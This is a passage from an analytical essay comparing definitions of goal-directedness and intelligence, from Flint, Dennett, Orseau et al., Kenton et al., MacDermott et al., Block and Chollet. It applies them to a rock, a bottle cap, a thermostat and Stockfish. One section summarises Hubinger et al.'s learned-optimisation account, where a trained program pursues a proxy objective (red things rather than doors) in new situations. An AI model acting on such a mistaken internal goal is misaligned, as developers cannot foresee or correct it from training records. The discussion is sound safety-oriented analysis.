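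The reviewer mainly objected that the definition omits learning. An agent can steer many different worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in, much as Legg and Hutter require. If we ignore this, AI risk falls into the same category as pandemics, because bacteria "optimise" for infection, although the two dangers need very different solutions.

Flint's definition also puts few limits on what can count as a target. When the sun heats one side of a rock, the heat spreads until the rock has the same temperature throughout. This happens wherever we heat it, so the rock is an optimising system with an even temperature as its target. A plastic bottle cap springs back after a gentle squeeze, so it is an optimising system with its original shape as the target. A satellite in low orbit also qualifies if the target is burnt wreckage on the ground, because drag from the thin air eventually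 brings it down.

These targets are less arbitrary than the goals we could earlier invent for any behaviour, because the system has to move towards them from many starting points. A rock can't qualify just by staying on one spot. But an observer who is free to choose the target can find one for most things that settle into a stable state.

If we measure the strength of an optimising system by how small the target set is compared with the basin, the result depends on how many possibilities we include, as it did for optimisation power. A program that keeps resetting a variable to zero scores far higher with a 64-bit variable than with an 8-bit one, even though the job is no harder.

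### Solvers that work in one step

The definition can also exclude systems that seem to optimise. Suppose a program has to minimise (*x* − 3)². It could improve a guess step by step, as in the square root example. Or it could set the slope, 2(*x* − 3), to zero and solve to get *x* = 3. The second method has no guess that moves towards the answer, so if someone changed a number halfway through the working, the program would give a wrong answer. It therefore fails Flint's test even though it finds the exact minimum, while a ball in a valley passes.

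The critic who raised this example argued that an optimisation problem doesn't involve time, so a definition of optimisation shouldn't need to either. Flint found the case fascinating but asked why needing time was a problem. Leaving out such cases matters if we want to use his definition for intelligence, though it may be acceptable if he was only defining a kind of physical process. An AI system that produced a brilliant plan in one step would qualify only as part of a larger system that included people who carried out the plan and dealt with whatever got in the way.

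### A ball that prefers to roll downhill

An online post from 2026 accepts the ball in the valley as a case of preference. It describes a ball by itself as having a "preference" for rolling because it is round. The ball and gravity together have a preference for rolling downhill, and the ball, gravity and a hill together have one for the ball being at a particular spot at the bottom. The post's author uses "preference" in a technical sense, and regards these preferences as the same kind of thing as human ones.

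The author also raises the main difficulty with this view, which is how to separate the preference for rolling downhill from the capability to do it. The author suspects that they are more or less the same thing for the ball and gravity, but they are clearly different for people. A hiker with a broken leg may want to get down a hill and be unable to, and a healthy hiker who could run down may prefer to stay at the top. We can't draw this distinction for the ball if we call its tendency a preference. The author wants to draw it for neural networks because it would be useful to examine their preferences and capabilities separately.

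If we accept that the ball has a preference, it also becomes hard to say that anything has gone wrong. Suppose a thermostat jams and the room settles at 9 °C. If a system prefers whatever state it tends towards, the broken thermostat prefers 9 °C. Bedau raised the same problem for anyone who counts every equilibrium as a goal, since faulty systems would then be directed at the wrong goals. AI safety researchers may have good reasons to want a wide concept of optimisation, but they also need to be able to ask whether a system could do something it isn't inclined to do.

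The post suggests that preferences and capabilities can be separated in more "symbolic" mechanisms, where changing one small part greatly changes what the system does without altering the larger parts. This is close to Flint's retargetability, and it applies to the thermostat. An electronic thermostat might store a setting of 20 °C as 10100 in binary and 21 °C as 10101. Flipping one bit changes the target temperature without changing what the boiler and sensor can do, whereas a valley has no small part that could be changed in this way.

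### Which of the four systems recover

The thermostat meets every version of the condition, including Nagel's, which is unsurprising because the feedback account grew out of the engineering of such devices. The condition therefore doesn't help anyone who wants to deny that thermostats achieve goals.

The rock fails for the goal critics gave it, because it doesn't return to its spot after a push. The bottle cap also fails for the goal of keeping the drink in, because it can't recover what has spilled. We don't need a baseline of random outcomes to show either failure. Both objects still meet Flint's definition for other targets, such as an even temperature or an undented shape. To exclude them for those targets too, we would have to require that the system supply its own energy or sense what it controls.

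Stockfish passes when it plays a weaker opponent. If someone moves one of its knights to a bad square in the middle of a game, it searches from the new position and will usually still win. It is also easy to retarget, because reversing the sign of every score would make it play to lose. Against an identical copy of itself, though, it draws most games. Under Flint's definition, its side would then have no tendency to win, although the program is as good at chess as before.

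The condition puts Stockfish in the same category as the thermostat without determining which is more intelligent. We might rank them by robustness, but we would have to compare an open window with a misplaced knight, and Flint doesn't offer a common scale for such different disturbances.

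## Fourth reply: a goal must explain the behaviour better than mechanics does

A marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom after a push, and we can predict this from the bowl's slope and gravity without mentioning a goal. The fourth reply is that we should say a system has a goal only if doing so predicts its behaviour better, or with less effort, than describing its mechanics does. This condition comes from Dennett, who needed a way to stop the intentional stance from applying even to a lectern. Researchers have since tried to turn it into a calculation.

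### Three ways to predict a chess program

Dennett distinguished three stances we can take towards a system. On the *physical stance*, we predict its behaviour from the laws of physics and its physical make-up. For Stockfish, this would mean following electric charges through billions of transistors. On the *design stance*, we assume the system works as its designers intended. For Stockfish, this would mean working through the whole search with pencil and paper. On the *intentional stance*, we ask what a rational agent in the system's position would do. Stockfish "believes" that the pieces are where they are and "wants" to win, so if you leave your queen where it can be captured for nothing, Stockfish will probably take it.

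That last prediction takes about a second, while nobody could finish the other two before the game was over. The quick prediction is less certain, because Stockfish may have found a checkmate that you missed, and it doesn't help in a quiet position with several good moves.

Physics explains a thrown stone's motion better than a goal does. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) explain in *Agents and Devices* that if we say the stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a parabola. Newton's laws give us the parabola directly, along with where and when the stone will land.

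Dennett described the thermostat as the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance. Orseau and colleagues think it is a borderline case because the mechanical and goal-based descriptions of it are about equally simple. We can say that it starts heating when the temperature is below the setting, or that it tries to keep the temperature close to the setting.

Their third example is the policy network from AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. The network can play at a high level by choosing each move from the current position, without looking ahead. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short. A system can therefore meet the condition without searching or planning, so the condition is still behavioural.

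The condition also excludes Daniel Filan's counterexamples, a bottle cap and his own liver. The cap's rigid shape is enough to predict that it will hold the drink in and that it will leak if it cracks. Treating his liver as having the goal of increasing his bank balance doesn't help predict what the liver does.

### Useful to whom?

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards), combined Dennett's idea with McCarthy's definition of intelligence. As Matuschak notes in *Rich Sutton*, Sutton pointed out in 2016 that McCarthy's definition doesn't explain how to identify goals. Sutton proposed that whether something has a goal depends partly on the observer. Someone who lives in a house understands the thermostat best as trying to maintain a temperature, while a technician repairing it does better to think about the sensor and the wiring.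 In a 2020 paper that mkschleg summarises in *sutton2020john*, Sutton defined a goal-achieving system as one that is "more usefully understood in terms of outcomes than in terms of mechanisms".

This describes how people talk about thermostats, and it explains why the resident and the technician can disagree without either being wrong. But if usefulness to a particular person is all that matters, whether a system has goals depends on what that person knows, and it can lose them when the person learns how it works. Someone who has never studied physics might find it useful to think that stones want to reach the ground. The idea that Stockfish wants to win would be of no use to someone who could run its code in their head.

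Dennett answered this by imagining Martians who can predict everything people do from physics alone. A woman on the telephone learns that her husband is bringing his boss home for dinner, and she asks him to pick up some wine. A human who overhears her can predict that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian can predict this too, but only after an enormous calculation, and the human's shortcut would look like magic to it. Dennett concluded that the Martians would be missing a real pattern in human behaviour, even though they could predict every instance of it. On this view, any observer can use the pattern, though some don't need it.

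Sutton (2023) has also described goals without mentioning observers. In the abstract of a talk at Stanford, he wrote that goals are "well formulated as maximizing an externally received number", which he called reward. A thermostat receives a temperature but doesn't try to maximise it, and nothing sends it a score, so it would have no goal in this sense. The two accounts may have different uses. An engineer building a learning system has to give it a goal, and a reward is a convenient way to do so. Someone who comes across an unfamiliar system can't look up its reward and has to ask which description of it works best.

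### Agents against devices

Orseau and colleagues replaced the human observer with a calculation. They consider a system that receives an input and returns an output at each step, and compare two kinds of explanation for the outputs. A *device* is a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs. An *agent* has a utility function and chooses outputs that score well on it, though it occasionally makes mistakes.

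Nobody knows in advance which device or which agent the system might be, so the calculation covers many of each. Each device hypothesis *d* gets a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The probability that devices as a group give to the observed behaviour is the weighted average:

M_device(behaviour) = Σ weight(*d*) × P(behaviour | *d*)

The mixture for agents works the same way, with a sum over possible goals. If the two kinds of explanation start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the system is an agent:

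P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

Suppose the observed behaviour has a probability of 1 in 1,000 if the system is a device and 1 in 100 if it is an agent. If the two were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the system is an agent is 0.01 / 0.011, or about 91%.

This calculation also shows the problem with goals invented after the fact. A utility function that gives 1 to the rock's exact history and 0 to everything else has to contain the whole history, so it is no shorter than a direct description of what the rock did. If longer descriptions get smaller weights, the invented goal has no advantage over that description. "Win at Go" is a better explanation of a player's behaviour because a few words account for thousands of moves.

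Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Their devices react only to the last move and the contents of the next cell, which can be a wall, a balloon of one of the four colours, or nothing. That makes 24 situations with four possible moves in each, so there are 4²⁴ different rules, or roughly 10¹⁴. Their agents have only four possible goals, one for each balloon.

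They report each result as a negative log likelihood, which is −ln of the probability that a mixture assigns to the triangle's moves. Lower is better, and a value 1 lower means that the mixture assigns those moves about 2.7 times the probability.

| Behaviour | Devices | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Taking a roundabout route to a balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 |
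| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

Running in circles is almost 300 million times as likely under the device explanation as under the agent explanation. For the triangle that goes straight to a balloon, the agent explanation is favoured by a factor of about 940. The roundabout route took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but the agent explanation is still favoured, because a system that only reacted to its surroundings would have been unlikely to reach such an awkward spot. A system can therefore count as having a goal while being rather bad at achieving it.

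Orseau and colleagues point out that a simple rule, "turn right when there is a wall in front", accounts for what the wall-follower does. They admit it is tempting to say that the wall-follower wants to avoid walls, but they think the temptation fades once we notice that the rule explains its behaviour.

The calculation assumes that every system is either one of the listed devices or one of the listed agents, so it favours whichever group predicts better, even when both predict badly. This happens with the random triangle. The devices win by 2.47, which gives a 92% probability that the triangle is a device. But giving each of the four directions a probability of 1/4 at every step would score 100 × ln 4, or 138.6, which beats both mixtures.

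### How the prior and the list of goals affect the result

In one of Orseau and colleagues' own experiments, the result depended on which goals the observer considered. The triangle headed for one balloon, then changed course and went to another. When the agents had to keep the same goal throughout, they scored 92.14, worse than the devices' 64.49 (lower is better). When the agents could change goals from time to time, they scored 30.30 on the same moves, much better than the devices.

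We can similarly give the triangle that runs in circles a fifth possible goal, under which each step of the circle is the only best move. Their formula averages over all possible error rates, which gives 25 faultless steps a probability of 1/26. If the new goal has the same weight as the other four, the circling has a probability of at least 1/5 × 1/26 under the agents, for a score of about 4.9. That beats the devices' 18.01, so the triangle, which was the clearest example of a device, is now classified as an agent.

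One could give "keep running in circles" a smaller weight because it is a suspicious goal, but by the same formula, the devices stay ahead only if that weight is below about 1 in 2.5 million. If each extra bit of description halves a goal's weight, the goal would have to take more than 21 bits to describe. The length of its description depends on the language we use, and Legg and Hutter had the same difficulty with the choice of reference machine.

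For a general version of their method, Orseau and colleagues consider weighting every computable device by the length of its program. But one of these programs could contain a planner and a goal. Describing an agent as a device then adds at most the length of the planner to the description, so the agent description's advantage can't grow beyond a fixed amount, however long we watch.

They suggest a different set of weights that also penalises devices for slow computation, so a device with a planner hidden inside it gets a lower weight. This can cause the opposite problem, where everything may start to look like an agent, because the agents aren't penalised for the computation their planning takes. To compensate, they propose handicapping the agents, for example by counting the length of each goal's description twice. They don't explain why they count it twice rather than three times, and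 it's hard to see what the reason could be.

Orseau and colleagues acknowledge this dependence, calling the result a *subjective* probability that should reflect what the observer already knows. The method is still an improvement on arguing about whether a thermostat "really" has a goal, because two people who disagree can compare their weights and lists of goals to see where they differ. But we can learn little from a number like 92% without knowing the weights and goals used to calculate it.

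### Changing what the actions do

Both Dennett's criterion and the agents-and-devices method judge a system by what it actually does. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) instead defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

They illustrate the idea with a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. If the pipe were wider, the rock would not change. By contrast, a company that sets its price to maximise profit would probably charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

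Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse can choose to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.3.

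An experimenter now moves the cheese so that it is on the left 90% of the time, and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. If the mouse switches to going left, it was going right *because of* the cheese. The experimenter can also make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the opposite side from the one it headed for. A mouse that wants cheese should then set off towards the side that usually has no cheese.

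A further experiment distinguishes what the mouse wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means to something else. Suppose the mouse's chance of getting cheese no longer depends on where it ends up. If it stops adjusting to the ice, it only cared about its position because of the cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that a series of such experiments correctly identifies a system's decisions and goals, assuming, among other things, that agents always choose the best available policy and that the experimenter can change each part of the system separately in ways the agents can respond to. Real mice don't meet the first assumption, so the proof helps show which experiments would be informative but doesn't guarantee that they will work.

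The thermostat fails this test. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will keep turning it on when the room is cold, making the room colder. It passed the test in the previous section, where someone changed the temperature by opening a window. Replacing the heater changes how its own actions affect the temperature, and the thermostat's rule doesn't allow for that.

But Kenton and colleagues add that the thermostat *together with the process that created it* is an agent, because its designers would have wired it differently if they had known it would control a cooler. They draw a similar distinction between a trained AI system and its training. They consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

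This fits Filan's view that the real optimiser behind the bottle cap was its designer. It also means that the cap passes if we include its designers, since they would have chosen a different shape for a different bottle. A doorstop passes for the same reason. Including the designers doesn't help us tell whether the thermostat has something the cap lacks, because they supply the adaptation in both cases.

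Kenton and colleagues make two objections to the method of Orseau and colleagues. First, it works poorly when a system has very few options. If the system makes only one yes-or-no choice, a single bit describes its behaviour, and no goal can shorten that description. Second, a method based only on actual behaviour may attribute a goal to a system that fits one by luck, as with the rock in the pipe. The rock is an odd example, because "it does nothing" is about as simple as a device can be. But the objection holds for a complicated mechanism that happens to produce good results, since only a change in circumstances will show whether those results were luck.

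### A score for how well a goal predicts

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, returned to prediction but replaced the yes-or-no verdict with a score. They call it maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It measures how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain utility function, U, than by guessing at random:

MEG_U(π) = max E_π[ Σ ( ln π_model(*d* | *s*) − ln(1/*n*) ) ]

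Here π is the system's actual policy, *d* is what it does, *s* is the information it has when it chooses, and *n* is the number of options. The sum runs over all its decisions, and E_π is the average over how the system actually behaves. For each level of success that a system pursuing U could have, there is a model policy that reaches that level and is otherwise as random as possible ("entropy" is a measure of randomness). The "max" selects the model that predicts the system best. Because the models cover every level of success, a clumsy system can still get some credit for having a goal.

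In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The utility function gives 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The model that predicts the mouse best assigns an 80% probability to it going towards the cheese, so the average log probability of the mouse's choice under the model is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random gives ln 0.5 = −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score for a single choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0.

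A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the cheese's position predicts its behaviour equally well. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that anyone who objects to this can make the scores negative for systems that do worse than chance.

Doubling every number in the utility function doesn't change a system's score on this measure. If nothing the system does can affect a goal, its score for that goal is 0, so a person can't be goal-directed about yesterday's weather. Easy goals also tend to score lower, because reaching a goal is weaker evidence of trying to when many policies would reach it. In one experiment, the best policy on a small grid scored 37.8 with one goal square, and 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9 with two, three and four. Optimisation power rests on a similar idea, but this score depends on how well the goal predicts the system's choices, and not just on where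 the system ends up.

When we don't know the goal, we can search a class of utility functions for the one that gives the highest score. On the same grid, the highest score stayed between about 32 and 35 however many goal squares there were. The policy always went to the nearest goal squares, so the narrower goal of reaching those squares explained its behaviour better than the goal it had been pursuing.

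Searching for the best goal brings back the rock's problem. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that if the class of goals is broad enough, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for goals about its own actions. They avoid this by measuring goals about something else, such as where the mouse ends up, so somebody has to choose what to measure. They warn that a low score may only show that we measured the wrong thing.

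They also criticise the causal test of Kenton and colleagues. That test requires us to label some variables as the fixed rules of the situation, such as how slippery the ice is, and the answer can depend on the labels. The same mouse counts as an agent if we include these variables in the diagram but not if we leave them out, although both diagrams describe essentially the same situation.

But the causal test can do some things that MEG can't. MEG measures only how a system behaves in the situations we observed, so if a lamp is always beside the cheese, a mouse that follows the smell of cheese and a mouse that has learned to turn towards the lamp get the same score for pursuing cheese. Moving the lamp would tell them apart. It is also hard to tell means from ends with MEG. If a system can affect next week only through what happens tomorrow, it must appear at least as goal-directed towards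 tomorrow's outcome as towards next week's. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that running MEG under changed conditions may help, and this combination looks more promising than either method alone.

### Does agency depend on a frame of reference?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that no refinement will remove this kind of dependence on the observer. On their account, an agent meets four conditions: it has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, it is the source of its own actions, it has a goal, and it adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that applying each condition first requires a choice that the system itself doesn't determine. They call the four choices together a reference frame.

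They illustrate the boundary with an example from the physicist Niels Bohr. When somebody uses a stick, we may count the stick as part of the person or the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing. Similarly, we could count the boiler as part of the thermostat or leave it out.

The source of an action is clear enough when a bird flaps its wings or a wrecking ball knocks over a wall. The energy that topples the wall comes from the ball, even though we could describe falling over as the wall's action. In general, though, what counts as the source depends on which causes we include in our model. Kenton and colleagues had already conceded that their own test is "relative to a frame" in this sense.

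Abel and colleagues observe that we can say a rock has the goal of rolling down a hill, or of convincing everyone who sees it that it is a rock. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 °C can have the goal of doing so. They add that a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour, a result from research on inferring rewards from behaviour. We need a further principle, such as a preference for simple goals or for useful ones, to call some goals meaningful and others not.

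Whether a system adapts depends on which changes in behaviour we count. A thermostat adapts if we count switching the boiler on and off as the temperature changes, but not if we count only changes to the rule it follows, because that rule stays the same. This is why the thermostat could pass the test with the open window and fail the test with the cooler without any disagreement about what it does.

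Abel and colleagues argue this philosophically and leave a formal definition of frames and a proof for later work. Their examples make a good case that assessments of agency depend on such choices. They also make the stronger claim that the choices are arbitrary, which is harder to accept. A frame in which the rock wants to convince people that it is a rock does not help us predict what happens when somebody kicks it. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that we might choose frames by how well they predict or explain, which would rule out many possible frames.

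Frame dependence isn't a defect in itself. A train passenger is at rest relative to her seat and moving at 100 miles an hour relative to the track, but that doesn't make speed a matter of opinion. We just have to say what we are measuring it against. However, physicists have exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, and nobody has such rules for agency. Two careful people could therefore reach opposite conclusions about a system and have no way to translate between them.

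Dependence on the frame becomes a defect when somebody can choose the frame after seeing the answer. A company that wanted to deny that its product has goals could draw the boundary around one harmless component, or count only goals that the product doesn't pursue. As with goals invented after the fact, the assessor should choose several reasonable frames before the test and try each one. For some systems, the answer will be the same in nearly all of them. In any reasonable frame, a person planning a holiday has goals and a stone in flight doesn't.

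### What a goal adds for each of the four systems

The rock has no goal by this standard. If we describe it as staying put until something moves it, we can predict everything we could by saying it wants to stay put, and also that it won't come back after a kick. The bottle cap has no goal either, because its shape and stiffness explain what it does.

The score on the measure from MacDermott and colleagues depends on what we count as an option, much as optimisation power depended on the baseline. If we say that these objects have only one option, they score ln 1 = 0. But if we treat the rock as choosing each minute between staying and moving, it always stays, and the goal of being on its spot gives it a score of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 per minute.

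The thermostat is still a borderline case. Describing it by its goal is useful to the resident but of little use to the technician. A thermostat that always makes the better of its two choices for keeping the room near its setting scores 0.69 per decision, the highest possible score for a system with two options. But a thermostat that has jammed with the heating on gets the same score for the goal of making the room as hot as possible. On the causal test, the finished thermostat is not an agent.

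Stockfish is the clearest case. Suppose a position has 30 legal moves, only three of which avoid defeat, and Stockfish always plays one of the three. If we assume its goal is to avoid losing, we give each of those three moves a probability of 1/3, compared with 1/30 for a random guess. The ratio is 10, so that one move scores ln 10, or about 2.3.

The causal test is harder to apply to Stockfish. If the players agree that knights now move differently, Stockfish will go on using the old rules and lose. If a programmer changes the rules in its code, it will search for good moves under the new ones, although its scoring network may score the positions badly. We could describe this as informing Stockfish of the change or as building a different program, and the test gives us no way to choose. A thermostat that can switch from heating to cooling needs somebody to design a rule for each setting,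 whereas Stockfish works out its new moves itself.

Stockfish ranks highest, the thermostat comes in the middle, and the rock and the cap rank lowest, as most people would expect. The ranking reflects how much a goal helps us predict each system, which is different from how intelligent it is. A copy of Stockfish with its scores reversed, so that it looks for the quickest way to lose, would be just as goal-directed as the original.

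## Definitions that require a particular way of working inside

The conditions so far mostly concern a system's behavior, either what it achieves or how well a goal predicts what it does. Some philosophers and AI researchers think behavior can never be enough evidence of intelligence, because two systems could behave identically while only one is intelligent. They prefer process definitions, which require a system to work in a particular way inside.

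### A machine that looks up its replies

The philosopher Ned Block gave the best-known argument for this view in his 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. He was arguing against the idea behind the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Judges can be too easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum had written a program of about 200 lines that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words such as "father", and his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Block therefore dropped the judge and considered a stronger behavioural definition, under which a system is intelligent, at least in conversation, if it has the capacity to respond sensibly to any series of remarks. A paralysed person has this capacity, as does a clever person pretending to be stupid.

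Block then described a machine that meets the definition. Its programmers list every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party's remarks all make sense. The list is enormous but finite, because people can type only finitely many strings of letters in an hour. To give the machine a consistent personality, the programmers might write the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations on its list that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the person answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with the three sentences so far and prints the fourth sentence of one of them.

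This machine can respond sensibly to anything, but Block held that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

Block rejected the idea that every machine's intelligence belongs to its programmers. If we built a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems, he argued, its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's intelligence doesn't belong to the parents who raised it. But the machine he described only repeats other people's responses. He compared it to a man who plays brilliantly against two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

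Block thought that beings whose minds work very differently from ours, such as Martians, could still be intelligent. He ruled out one way of producing behaviour but didn't say what the right ways have in common, beyond suggesting that they might involve applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving.

### Could the machine exist?

The obvious reply is that nobody could build such a machine. Block considered an estimate that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences. If an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) calculates that even a table covering every 100-word conversation in a vocabulary of 10,000 words would need 10⁴⁰⁰ entries. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) points out that the resources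 the table needs grow exponentially with the length of the conversation.

Block answered that his machine only has to be logically possible. The behavioural definition is a claim about what intelligence *is*, so a single conceivable counterexample refutes it. (He also speculated that if matter is infinitely divisible, the machine's tapes might fit inside a human head.)

This seems a good answer for a philosopher analysing a concept, but someone testing a real machine can still use the fact that the table would be impossibly large. If a computer that fits in a room converses well about anything for an hour, it can't be looking up whole conversations, so the tester can infer something about how it works inside from its behaviour and size together. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) reports a proposal along these lines by David Dowe, who wanted the Turing test to require a compressed representation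 of the subject under discussion.

Block argued that anyone who adds such a condition concedes that the insides matter. He also doubted that the condition would be enough. A computer that simulated every particle in a philosopher's body could avoid the exponential growth, but he thought it would be calculating the paths of particles and not doing philosophy. This example is less persuasive than the lookup table, because an accurate simulation of a brain would presumably reason through the same steps as the brain.

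A penalty for size also has little effect on small tables. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* gives a table with *m* entries of *b* bits each a score of log₂ *m* / (*mb*). A table with 1,024 entries of 100 bits each scores 10 / 102,400, or about 0.0001, and Block's machine scores even closer to zero. But a thermostat's whole policy fits in a table with two entries of two bits each, "cold, on" and "warm, off", which scores 1/4. So the thermostat scores far higher than Block's machine, which can talk about anything.

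Chess programmers have built lookup tables for endgames with up to seven pieces, and a program that uses them can play those endgames perfectly with hardly any search. In a narrow enough domain, we can learn little from good results about how a system gets them.

### Search guided by an internal objective

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score highly on an objective explicitly represented within the system. Planning programs and the learning algorithms used to train neural networks meet this definition. Daniel Filan's bottle cap fails to meet it because it runs no search.

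Two imaginary thermostats show how this differs from a behavioural definition. An ordinary one closes a contact when its metal strip bends. The other predicts the room's temperature with the boiler on and with it off, then picks the option whose prediction is closer to the setting. The two could switch the boiler at the same moments, but only the one that makes predictions is an optimiser under this definition.

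Hubinger and colleagues care about the difference because it could affect what a trained system does in new situations. Suppose developers reward a program for reaching doors in a maze, and all the doors in training happen to be red. The program might learn to search for routes to doors or for routes to red things, and it would earn the same reward either way. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, a program that searches for red things will skilfully find routes to those objects instead of the doors. Developers could predict this if they knew the program's internal objective, but not from its training record alone.

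They also accept that a goal can be invented after the fact for any system, even a brick, but they consider this neither interesting nor useful to know. They expect the objective to be more meaningful in a system that searches, because it selects actions by how well they score on that objective.

This expectation is the weakest part of the definition. Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective. AlphaGo's policy network, which plays Go well without looking ahead, suggests that search isn't necessary. The thermostat that makes predictions shows that search can be almost as trivial as a bending strip.

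### Learning new skills efficiently

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills over some range of tasks, given the knowledge it started with (its priors), its experience, and how far the tasks require it to go beyond that experience.

Chollet's reason is that developers can produce skill without intelligence. They can write the solution into the program, as the developers of the chess computer Deep Blue did, or they can supply unlimited data. Suppose a table stores a good action for a huge number of situations in a video game and, in any new situation, uses the action stored for the most similar one. With enough entries, the table could master the game, but its ability to generalise would be tiny and would not grow as entries were added. Such a table is close to Block's machine. He also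 gives the example of OpenAI Five, which learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years of play and beat top players. Within days of its public release, people who weren't champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

Like Block, Chollet credits a hand-written solution to whoever wrote it. He considers such a program no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a written proof. In his formal framework, an intelligent system produces a "skill program" for a task, and a tester then freezes the program and measures its skill by scoring it on new situations. To assess the intelligence of the system that produced the program, the tester also has to know what the developers built in and how much practice the system needed. Two systems could produce chess programs that play identically, even though one system learned from a hundred matches and the other needed a hundred million.

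This makes the definition less purely about process than one based on search. A tester who controls the training can measure how quickly a system learns without examining its internals. But nobody can work out the score from the system's current behavior alone.

Chollet doesn't claim to have found the "one true" definition, and says his aim is to help people build more flexible AI. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, one speaker doubts that learning skills efficiently is all we intuitively mean by intelligence, but agrees that it is one sign of it. The doubt seems justified, because an elderly doctor who has become slow to learn new techniques may still be able to reason her way to a difficult diagnosis.

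### Rules that change with use

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, look at what happens to a signal as it passes through a system. They sort systems into three classes:

- *Class I* systems have no memory. The output is the current input multiplied by some factor, plus noise.
- *Class II* systems have an internal state, so past inputs affect the response, but the rule for combining past and present stays fixed.
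- *Class III* systems change their own rule in response to their past activity.

They propose that belonging to Class III is necessary but not sufficient for agency. They argue that we need to look inside a system because we can't distinguish agency from mimicry by behaviour alone.

They simulated a device from each class and plotted its output against an oscillating input. The plot for the "thermostat" was two straight lines. The Class II device was a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltage or current it received earlier. Its plot was a loop, because the same voltage produced different currents at different times. The Class III device was a memristor that also adjusted its own sensitivity, and its loop gradually drifted.

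These plots show real differences between the three devices, but the classes are harder to apply to other systems. The simulated thermostat switches back and forth on a timer regardless of its input, so it works more like a time switch. Kagan and colleagues put on/off thermostats in Class I but put "Bang Bang" thermostats, an engineer's name for much the same thing, in Class II. A real thermostat with a gap between its switching-on and switching-off temperatures has some memory, because when the room temperature is inside the gap, whether the boiler is on depends on whether the room was last too cold or too warm.

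The boundary of Class III is also unclear. In Kagan and colleagues' equations, the rule that changes is updated by another rule that never changes. We could therefore describe the whole device as having one fixed rule and a larger internal state, which would put it in Class II. Kagan and colleagues reject the view that agency depends on a frame of reference, because agency would then not be an objective feature of a system. But their classification seems to depend on what we call the rule and what we call the state.

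### Outcomes or mechanisms?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo has criticized definitions by outcome more generally, including Legg's definition of intelligence and a definition of "transformative AI" by the size of its effect on the world. He accepted that such definitions make it clearer what people are talking about, but thought they make it harder to understand how and why the thing being defined might come about. For example, many different technologies could transform society, and whether they do may depend on politics and economics as much as on the technology.

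One reply was that we don't fully understand how human intelligence works, so it is better to refer to the outcome than to a made-up story about the process. Another was that we need to know what outcome we want before we can search for a process that produces it.

The proposals above support both sides. They require search, efficient learning or self-changing rules, and nobody has shown that intelligence consists of any of these. But knowing a system's mechanism helps us predict its performance. If we know that Stockfish searches, we can expect it to play better with more time. A program that looks up its endgame moves in a table won't improve with more time, and we couldn't learn that from its past results alone.

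### What broad success reveals about the inside

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) avoids some of this disagreement by deriving what a system must contain from what it can achieve. It proves that an agent that succeeds at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have an internal model of the world. For such agents, this contradicts the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument in the 1990s that the world is its own best model, so an intelligent system doesn't need an internal representation of it.

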